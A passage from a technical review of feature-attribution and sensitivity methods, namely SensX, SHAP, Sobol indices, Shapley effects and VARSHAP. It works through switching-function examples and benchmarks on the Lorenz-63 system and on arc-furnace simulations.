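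At the input (0.5, 1, −1), the output is 1. If every walk stays within 0.4 of this input, $x_1$ stays positive, so $x_2$ has an elementary effect of 1 in every walk and the other two features have none. This is correct for $x_2$, which matters here, and for $x_3$, which doesn't. But $x_1$ also gets no credit, because the walks are too short to change its sign. Whether it should get credit depends on how large a change the user has in mind.

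### How SensX adapts the walks to one prediction

Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, turn Morris's method into a local attribution method for black-box models. Their 2025 preprint gives the details. Each walk starts at the input $x$ and ends at a point $e$ drawn uniformly from a box around it. Along the way, the features change one at a time, in random order, from their values in $x$ to their values in $e$. The score of feature $i$ is its mean absolute effect over $n_w$ walks:

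$$s_i=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{\text{walks}}\left|\frac{q(\text{after }i\text{ changes})-q(\text{before }i\text{ changes})}{e_i-x_i}\right|,$$

where $q$ is any number computed from the model's output, such as its confidence that a face is smiling.

The size of the box depends on a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If feature $j$ has a lower limit $f_j^-$, an upper limit $f_j^+$ and a total range $r_j=f_j^+-f_j^-$, its side of the box is

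$$\bigl[\max(f_j^-,\,x_j-\delta r_j),\ \min(f_j^+,\,x_j+\delta r_j)\bigr].$$

At $\delta=0$ the box contains only the input, and at $\delta=1$ it covers the whole allowed range.

SensX chooses $\delta$ separately for each input. By default it tries 50 values from 0.02 to 1, draws 1,000 random points from each box and records the median of $q$. As the box grows, the median typically moves away from the original prediction and then levels off. SensX uses the $\delta$ beyond which the median stays nearly constant, allowing its total change and its slope each to be up to 10 per cent of the range of $q$. (The preprint defines this as the largest such $\delta$, but that would always be 1, so "largest" must be a mistake for "smallest".) If the median hardly changes at any box size, $\delta$ is 0 and the method doesn't apply.

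For the switching function at (0.5, 1, −1), the exact median is 0.75 at $\delta=0.25$, 0.25 at $\delta=0.5$, and 0 from $\delta=0.75$ onwards. The rule therefore gives a $\delta$ of about 0.75. The table shows the exact SensX scores for several box sizes.

| $\delta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 (calibrated) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
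| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At the calibrated size, $x_1$ can fall below zero, so the switch gets credit, but so does $x_3$. Even so, $x_2$ scores three times as high as $x_3$, because every walk starts on the side of the switch where $x_2$ affects the output. Morris's original walks can start anywhere, so their scores don't reflect which side the input is on.

SensX needs no reference input because each step compares two successive versions of the input being explained. It needs no training data if the user can set the limits from general knowledge, such as the lowest and highest possible brightness of a pixel. But Aggarwal and colleagues took the limits from the training set in every application in the preprint.

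### The synthetic benchmark

The preprint compares SensX with SHAP on four synthetic datasets, each with ten features and 100,000 cases. The features are standard normal, except for $x_{10}$ in the switch dataset, which comes from a normal distribution centred at either 3 or −3.

| Dataset | What determines the label | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $x_1x_2$ | 2 |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | 4 |
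| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(0.2x_1)+\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}-2.4$ | 4 |
| Switch | the orange-skin formula on $x_1$ to $x_4$ if $x_{10}$ is from the group at 3, otherwise the additive formula on $x_5$ to $x_8$ | 5 |

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on 80 per cent of each dataset and explained its predictions for 1,000 of the remaining cases. Their top-k accuracy is stricter than the usual one because a case counts as correct only if all of the k highest-ranked features are relevant. They repeated every run with 100 random seeds and compared the medians.

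SensX matched or beat SHAP in every comparison. It reached 100 per cent accuracy in eight comparisons, while SHAP did so in two. The largest differences were on the additive data, where SensX's accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher, and on the switch data, where it was up to 52 per cent higher.

The 2026 paper reports a top-2 accuracy of 95 per cent for SensX and 58 per cent for the best variant of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients on a synthetic benchmark whose relevant features vary by input. The benchmark may be the switch dataset, which fits this description. If so, a random ranking would score 22 per cent, so KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients found useful information but still failed in at least two cases in five.

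Neither comparison includes LIME. In the preprint, Aggarwal and colleagues chose SHAP because it is the most widely used method and because it "theoretically unifies" several others, including LIME. That is a poor reason to leave LIME out, since LIME's kernel gives different scores from SHAP's. LIME would also have been an interesting comparison because, when fitted close enough to the input (0.5, 1, −1), it gives the switching function slopes of 0, 1 and 0, the same scores as short walks. Aggarwal and colleagues also considered L2X, but it requires the number of important features in advance. They dropped another method, TERP, after preliminary runs in which it was slower and less accurate than SHAP.

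The preprint reports the best setting for each method, chosen from seven walk counts for SensX (100 to 15,000) and three sample counts for SHAP (100 to 1,000). Choosing from more settings gives SensX a small advantage, and a user without a ground truth couldn't choose this way.

At these settings, SensX ran between 21 and 158 times faster than SHAP, even though it makes many queries. Calibration alone takes 50,000 queries per input at the default settings, and 15,000 walks through ten features take another 150,000. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote SensX to run many queries in parallel on a powerful graphics processor, which probably explains much of the difference.

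### Faces and cells

Two larger studies in the preprint have no ground truth. In the first, Aggarwal and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of neural network for images, to recognize smiles and eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Each photograph has 150,528 features, one for each colour of each pixel. SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory for one image, while SensX needed at most 10 gigabytes and seven minutes per walk.

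The highest scores were around the mouth for smiles, and on the bridge of the nose and the frames for eyeglasses. Altering the top 1,514 features, 1 per cent of the total, brought the network's confidence in the smile below 50 per cent, which is better evidence for the scores than that their locations seem plausible. For eyeglasses, it took 38,579 features, or 26 per cent. The scores also formed a grid that matched the 16-by-16-pixel patches into which the network divides an image. SensX treats all pixels alike, so the grid must come from the way the network responds to altered images.

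In the second study, networks identified 21 types of lung cell from the activity of 56,239 genes. For every type but one, moderate changes to the 284 top-ranked genes typically brought the networks' confidence below 50 per cent. According to the 2026 paper, SensX also did best on such cell classifiers when measured by how fast the output changes as the top features change. SensX ranks features by nearly the same quantity, so this result is unsurprising and provides little evidence about whether the ranking is right.

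Aggarwal and colleagues also applied SensX to a system of several connected models that analyses tissue images, where neither KernelSHAP nor Integrated Gradients could be used. With SensX, they found that the system relied on grid artefacts from preprocessing. Such a finding is more useful than a plausible heat map because an engineer could check it by changing the preprocessing.

### How much of the gap comes from SHAP's baseline

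The exact Shapley values for the switching function depend heavily on the baseline, which can be a single state or a sample of training data, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes. The table assumes that $x_1$ is positive in the input and that the baseline for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is zero or averages zero. The last column gives the share of inputs for which $x_3$ outranks $x_2$, even though $x_3$ has no effect on the output unless $x_1$ changes.

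| Baseline for $x_1$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | $x_3$ outranks $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a positive value | 0 | $x_2$ | 0 | never |
| the whole dataset | $(x_2-x_3)/4$ | $0.75\,x_2$ | $0.25\,x_3$ | 1 in 6 |
| zero or a negative value | $(x_2-x_3)/2$ | $0.5\,x_2$ | $0.5\,x_3$ | 1 in 2 |

So the same software, with no sampling error, can rank these two features perfectly or no better than chance. This happens because a negative baseline for $x_1$ puts the model on the other side of the switch in every subset where $x_1$ is unknown, and there $x_3$ determines the output. *Regional Explanations* criticizes Shapley values and LIME more generally, arguing that both can credit features they shouldn't, even with exact computation and independent features.

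The same thing can happen in the switch dataset. When the baseline is a sample of training data, about half of the sample belongs to the additive group, where $x_5$ outweighs the other features so strongly that its sign alone gives the right label about 97 per cent of the time. For an input in the orange-skin group, learning $x_5$ while $x_{10}$ is unknown can therefore shift the expected output by about 0.25, enough to put $x_5$ among the top features even though it doesn't affect that input. The problem with a baseline of zero is that the network has had little training there, since only about 2 per cent of cases have an $x_{10}$ within 1 of zero.

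A baseline from the same group as the input would avoid both problems, but choosing it requires knowing that $x_{10}$ is the switch, which is what the explanation should reveal. The 58 per cent is the best result among several variants, so it doesn't come from one unlucky baseline. The baseline likely causes much of the gap, but KernelSHAP would probably need a different baseline for each input to close it.

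The results on the additive data may have another cause. The first feature dominates the label there as well, so a network could classify nearly all cases correctly while almost ignoring $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. The benchmark still counts these features as relevant because they appear in the formula. SHAP may therefore score lower for correctly reporting that the network makes little use of them.

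### Is SensX's range a baseline under another name?

SensX works largely like a common method for estimating Shapley values. That method draws a random order and a random point from the background data, replaces the input's features one at a time with the point's, and averages the changes in output. SensX walks do the same, with the box as the background data. If SensX didn't divide by the step or take absolute values, its scores would equal the interventional Shapley values for that background, apart from their sign.

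This explains why 0.75 and 0.25 appear both in the SHAP table, for the whole dataset, and in the SensX table, for a wide box. SHAP multiplies them by the feature values and SensX doesn't. At the input (0.5, 0.2, −1), SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0.15 and $x_3$ a score of −0.25, so it wrongly ranks $x_3$ higher by magnitude. SensX with $\delta=1$ gives 0.75 and 0.25. SensX therefore doesn't reduce a feature's score for being close to its average, which is an advantage when the aim is to find what the output responds to. But it still gives $x_3$ credit once the box is wide enough to include the other side of the switch.

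The same is true of the switch dataset. The training values of $x_{10}$ run from about −7 to 7, so walks from an input with $x_{10}=3$ keep $x_{10}$ positive as long as $\delta$ is below about 0.2. With a larger $\delta$, they cross zero, and the features in the other formula start to get nonzero scores.

One drawback of dividing by the step is that a SensX score, like a slope, depends on the feature's units. The synthetic features had similar scales, as did the pixels and the gene measurements. On a bank's data, the analyst would have to rescale income and age first, and the choice of scale would affect the ranking.

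SensX also changes features independently, so like interventional SHAP it can query the model on unrealistic inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes this problem for perturbation-based methods in general. With ten standard normal features and 80,000 training cases, the widest box extends about 4.3 on each side of zero. The squared distance from the centre then averages about 62 for a random point in the box, compared with 10 for a training case and typically about 41 for the most extreme training case. A smaller $\delta$ reduces this problem, but calibration chooses $\delta$ by how the output changes, without checking whether the inputs are realistic.

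*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but makes the background local. It replaces unknown features with normally distributed values centred on the input, with a variance of $\alpha$ times the feature's variance in the training data. It then scores each feature by how much knowing it reduces the variance of the output. For the switching function at $x_1=0.5$, a value of $\alpha=0.04$ almost never takes $x_1$ below zero, so $x_2$ gets practically all the credit. With $\alpha=1$, this happens in 19 per cent of draws, and $x_3$ also gets credit. The user has to choose $\alpha$, as with the limits and tolerances in SensX.

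These choices are still easier to defend than a reference input. A biologist can say that a gene's activity can't be negative or exceed a certain level, but may have no good candidate for a "neutral" cell. The user can also vary the range. If $x_2$ stays first from $\delta=0.1$ to $\delta=1$, as it does in the switching example, the ranking doesn't depend on the calibration. The score of $x_1$ is zero for small boxes and close to that of $x_2$ for large ones, so a small change in $x_1$ has no effect on this prediction but a large one may.

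## Variance-based sensitivity analysis on systems with known equations

Morris's method and SensX average the size of a feature's effects, while Sobol's method divides the output's variance. Engineers often apply these methods to physical systems whose equations they know. Those equations can also provide the ground truth for testing SHAP and similar methods on a model trained to imitate the system.

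### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give two Sobol indices for each input $X_i$ of a model $Y=f(X)$:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other inputs. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the output's variance that disappears, on average, when someone learns $X_i$ alone. The total index $T_i$ is the share that remains when they know everything except $X_i$. If the inputs are independent, the total index includes the input's interactions with other inputs and the first-order index doesn't.

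The model $f=x_1x_2$ is an extreme case. Suppose the two inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected output given $x_1$ is $x_1\times0=0$ for every value of $x_1$, so $S_1=0$. Given $x_2$, the output still has variance $x_2^2$, which averages 1. The output's total variance is also 1, so $T_1=1$. By symmetry, $S_2=0$ and $T_2=1$. The first-order indices therefore add up to 0 and the total indices to 2, so neither pair divides the output variance between the inputs.

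Shapley effects solve this by applying the Shapley formula with the value function

$$v(S)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the example, $v$ is 0 for either input alone and 1 for both, so each input's Shapley effect is $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1.

Shapley effects differ from global SHAP scores, which Palar and colleagues describe as averages of absolute SHAP values. For $f=2x_1+x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, the Shapley effects are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1, because each input's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of its coefficient. The average absolute SHAP values have a ratio of 2 to 1.

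When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices are harder to interpret. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), they no longer give the percentage of variance that an input explains. The table shows why for standard normal inputs. Each cell gives the value for $x_1$, then $x_2$.

| Model | Correlation | First-order | Total | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
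| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 1, 0.64 | 0.36, 0 | 0.68, 0.32 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the "total" index is smaller than the first-order index because knowing one input tells you much about the other. Shapley effects still add up to 1, but they rely on conditional expectations, so, like conditional SHAP, they assign importance to $x_2$ in the model $f=x_1$. The Sobol indices are more informative in that row, where a first-order index of 0.64 and a total index of 0 mean that $x_2$ carries information about the output but adds nothing once $x_1$ is known.

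Variance-based indices also take many model runs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) estimated Sobol indices for a model of material strength with ten inputs, treating the estimates from two million runs as the truth. The same estimator was unreliable with about 1,000 runs. They also fitted an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, to 1,000 runs, and the indices calculated from it matched the truth. An index that compares whole distributions of the output instead of variances ranked a different input second.

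In one controlled test, Shapley effects identified relevant features better than SHAP did. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) trained tree-based classifiers on synthetic data with six relevant features and checked whether each method ranked those six highest. When the rarer class had 200 cases per feature, Shapley effects usually did so, while average absolute SHAP values rarely did. With 100 cases per feature, both methods succeeded occasionally at most, although the classifiers separated the classes perfectly in both settings. The test covers only one way of generating data for these classifiers, and its ground truth is which features are relevant in the data, which may differ from the features the classifiers used.

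### Sensitivity and attribution at the same point

Sobol indices describe feature importance over a whole range of inputs. At a single input, a feature can be the most important by one measure and irrelevant by another. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) illustrates this with $f=\sin(x_1)+\cos(x_2)$ at the input (0, 0), where the output is 1.

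At $x_1=x_2=0$, the slopes are $\cos(0)=1$ for $x_1$ and $-\sin(0)=0$ for $x_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $x_1$. But $x_1$ contributes $\sin(0)=0$ to the output and $x_2$ contributes $\cos(0)=1$, so relative to zero, the whole output comes from $x_2$. Sensitivity also has units of output per unit of input, while attribution has units of output.

"Counted from zero" here means from an output of zero. If a user instead sets the baseline inputs to zero, the baseline equals the input, so there is no difference to attribute.

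| Measure at (0, 0) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Value of each term | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline inputs (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional SHAP, background spread evenly from −π to π | 0 | 1 |
| Sobol index over the same range | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row is correct for what it measures. A test that used only the gradient as its reference would mark SHAP as wrong here even if the software computed it correctly.

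### A network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system

Ieuan Higgs and three colleagues dealt with this problem in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* by giving each family of methods its own reference. They used a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac83z.$$

Over time, the state $(x,y,z)$ traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. A small change in the state usually has little effect on the forecast within a lobe, but between the lobes it can send the state into the other lobe.

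Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. They used 64 per cent of the data from a 200,000-step simulation for training. The network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the held-out test data.

The true sensitivities come from differentiating the equations. A small change $\delta$ in the state grows or shrinks according to

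$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\begin{pmatrix}-10&10&0\\28-z&-1&-x\\y&x&-\tfrac83\end{pmatrix}\delta.$$

Tracking a small change in each variable for 0.25 time units gives nine derivatives, one for each pair of starting variable and forecast variable. Weather forecasters call this method a tangent-linear model. It doesn't use the network, so it is an independent reference.

Higgs and colleagues built three references from these derivatives:

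- For plain gradients, they used the derivatives themselves.
- For Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network layer by layer, they multiplied the derivatives by the starting state.
- For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, they averaged the derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the starting state and multiplied by the distance.

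The comparison covered seven methods at 500 states: plain gradients, Input×Gradient, three versions of LRP, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values. It did not include LIME.

Plain gradients came closest to the known sensitivities. Each of the other methods matched the reference for its own family best. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. These figures exclude a version of LRP that ignores negative contributions, which matched less well. Signs were a weaker test, agreeing at 0.90 to 1.00 for matching references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones.

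SHAP therefore didn't recover the sensitivities, but it came close to the reference attributions. The reference uses the Integrated Gradients formula, whose results can differ from Shapley values when features interact, so even a perfect SHAP explanation might not match it exactly.

SHAP's results for the same network also changed with the reference state. When Higgs and colleagues used the average state, $y$ was by far the most important variable, mainly because of its effect on the forecast of $z$. When they instead used real states close to the one being explained, $x$ and $y$ were both important, especially between the lobes, and the pattern looked much like that of plain gradients.

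Integrated Gradients depended on the baseline in the same way. When the baseline was the average state, the two lobes got similar scores. When it was a state at the far left of the left lobe, scores were near zero around that state and grew towards the right lobe. A variable can appear important just because its value is far from the baseline.

### Dividing local variance with VARSHAP

Drawing the background from nearby states brought SHAP closer to measuring sensitivity. VARSHAP, the local method of Gajewski and colleagues, divides the variance of the output among the features, whereas SHAP divides the prediction. It replaces the change in expected output in the Shapley formula with the drop in variance, $\operatorname{Var}_S-\operatorname{Var}_{S\cup\{j\}}$, where $\operatorname{Var}_S$ is the variance of the output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary around theirs.

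In the sine and cosine example, suppose both features vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sine then has a variance of 0.082 and the cosine 0.004, so $x_1$ gets 96 per cent of the credit. VARSHAP's result is consistent with the gradient here, although its scores don't indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

Gajewski and colleagues chose variance because they wanted a measure that treats upward and downward deviations alike and adds up over independent features. They prove that the square, up to a constant factor, is the only continuous function of the deviation that meets these requirements. For a linear model, each feature's score is its squared coefficient times its variance, as with Shapley effects for independent inputs.

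VARSHAP was compared with SHAP and LIME on trained networks and hand-coded models. In one experiment, imaginary patients in three groups each had two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the first dataset, the output was $x_1+0.2x_2$ for everyone. In the second, the output for one group was changed to $x_1-0.05x_1x_2$. The patient at (0, 0) belonged to a group whose formula stayed the same.

For this patient, SHAP's score for $x_2$ went from positive to negative, while VARSHAP and LIME gave nearly the same scores as before. The results were similar for the hand-coded models, so a badly trained network can't be the cause. SHAP measures the distance from the average output, which changed, so the change in its score is consistent with what it measures, though Gajewski and colleagues call it a flaw.

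In another experiment, the output was $|x_1+x_2|$ and a third feature was irrelevant. Near the kink at $x_1+x_2=0$, LIME gave the irrelevant feature a substantial share of the credit, even in the hand-coded model. VARSHAP and SHAP gave it almost none. Gajewski and colleagues attribute this to LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear. Sampling noise probably plays a part too, because a linear fit to enough independent samples would give an irrelevant feature a coefficient of zero. At the kink, the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on either side cancel, so even a little noise in the third coefficient is large by comparison.

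These hand-coded models provide better evidence than the paper's rankings on real data, which have no ground truth. One ranking measure replaces features and checks whether the output changes as the scores predict. With random replacement values, a KernelSHAP variant ranked first of eight variants and the three LIME variants ranked last. With a fixed "black" value, a LIME variant ranked first, the same KernelSHAP variant ranked last, and VARSHAP ranked in between.

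### An earlier test on an arc furnace

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (2024), which preceded the Lorenz study, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues compared explanations with the known sensitivities of an electric arc furnace, which melts steel. They rewrote a chemical simulation of the furnace so that software could differentiate it, and generated about 10,000 cases. They trained models to predict the steel's carbon content from inputs such as arc power and oxygen flow. They added increasing amounts of noise to the training data, then explained predictions for clean data.

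The evaluation multiplied the score an explanation gave each feature by the feature's value, then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 within each case. It did the same with the true sensitivities. The explanation's final score was 1 minus the average squared difference between the two sets of values. Random data gave about 0.55.

SHAP and LIME did poorly. On a simpler test with two features and a polynomial formula, they failed to recover the sensitivities even without noise. Gradient-based methods did much better when the model fitted well, but their scores fell as noise made the predictions worse. For a tree-based model, averaging the gradients over similar cases helped.

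SHAP's failure is weak evidence about the quality of its explanations, because the reference values are slopes, as in Piaggesi and colleagues' test. For example, a model might learn $f=2x_1+x_2$ perfectly, with both features spread evenly around 0. Multiplying by the feature values turns the exact SHAP values into $2x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the true sensitivities into $2x_1$ and $x_2$. With two features, the rescaling turns the larger number into 1 and the smaller into 0, so only their order matters. If both features change sign, the order of the true values reverses but SHAP's stays the same. Exact SHAP values are therefore right for half of the inputs and score 0.5, no better than guessing. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours methods that estimate sensitivities.

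### Model error and explainer error

The fall in the gradient scores as noise increased has a different cause. Let $A(f)$ be the exact score that a method defines for the physical system $f$, let $A(\hat f)$ be the exact score for the trained model $\hat f$, and let $a$ be the score that the software returns. Then

$$a-A(f)=\underbrace{\bigl[a-A(\hat f)\bigr]}_{\text{explainer error}}+\underbrace{\bigl[A(\hat f)-A(f)\bigr]}_{\text{model error}}.$$

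A test that compares explanations with the physical system measures only the combined error of the fitted model and the explanation method. For example, if the true formula is $x^2$ and someone fits a straight line to data from −5 to 5, the best line is flat. A gradient method correctly reports that the line's slope is 0 at $x=3$, but the slope of the true formula there is 6, so the method appears to have failed.

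Mamalakis and colleagues tried to make model error negligible in a test on images of circles and squares. They trained a network on 450,000 images until it classified more than 99 per cent of new ones correctly. They argued that comparing explanations with the known answer is fair only if the network has learned the task almost perfectly.

Accurate predictions may still not be enough when the reference is a slope. Suppose the true system is $f=x$, with $x$ standard normal, and the model has learned $\hat f=x+0.01\sin(100x)$. Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, and it explains more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. But its slope is $1+\cos(100x)$, which varies between 0 and 2. At $x=1$, the model's slope is 1.86 and its SHAP value, measured from a baseline of 0, is 0.995, while both are 1 for the true system. Compared with the true system, the gradient looks badly wrong and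 SHAP looks nearly perfect, although both describe the model exactly.

The Lorenz network may have had a milder form of this problem. Software can compute a network's gradient exactly, so nearly all the gap between the plain gradients and the true sensitivities must be model error. Higgs and colleagues found that explanations tended to agree least with their references in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors don't grow quickly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities.

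Their measure of agreement may exaggerate this. It compares the direction of the nine scores with that of the nine reference values and ignores their overall size. True sensitivities are small in the lobes, so an error of the same size changes the direction more there than between the lobes. Either way, low agreement in the lobes is a poor reason to reject an explainer.

Testers can separate the two errors by also running the explainer on the true equations, as Gajewski and colleagues did with their hand-coded models. They can also calculate exact scores for the trained network. This is easy for a system with three inputs, because calculating Shapley values then requires only eight subsets of the inputs. Both errors matter to someone who wants to learn about the furnace or the atmosphere rather than the network.

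Sobol indices are less vulnerable to model error than gradients because they depend on the model's outputs, not its slopes. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, proves that first-order indices calculated from a fitted model approach the true ones as the data grows, if the model's average squared error goes to zero and some technical conditions hold. The proof assumes independent inputs. In the Lorenz system, the variables depend on each other, so replacing one while keeping the others produces states that the system never visits. SHAP relies on predictions for such states when it uses the average state as its reference, and a small average error on real states doesn't guarantee that those predictions are accurate.
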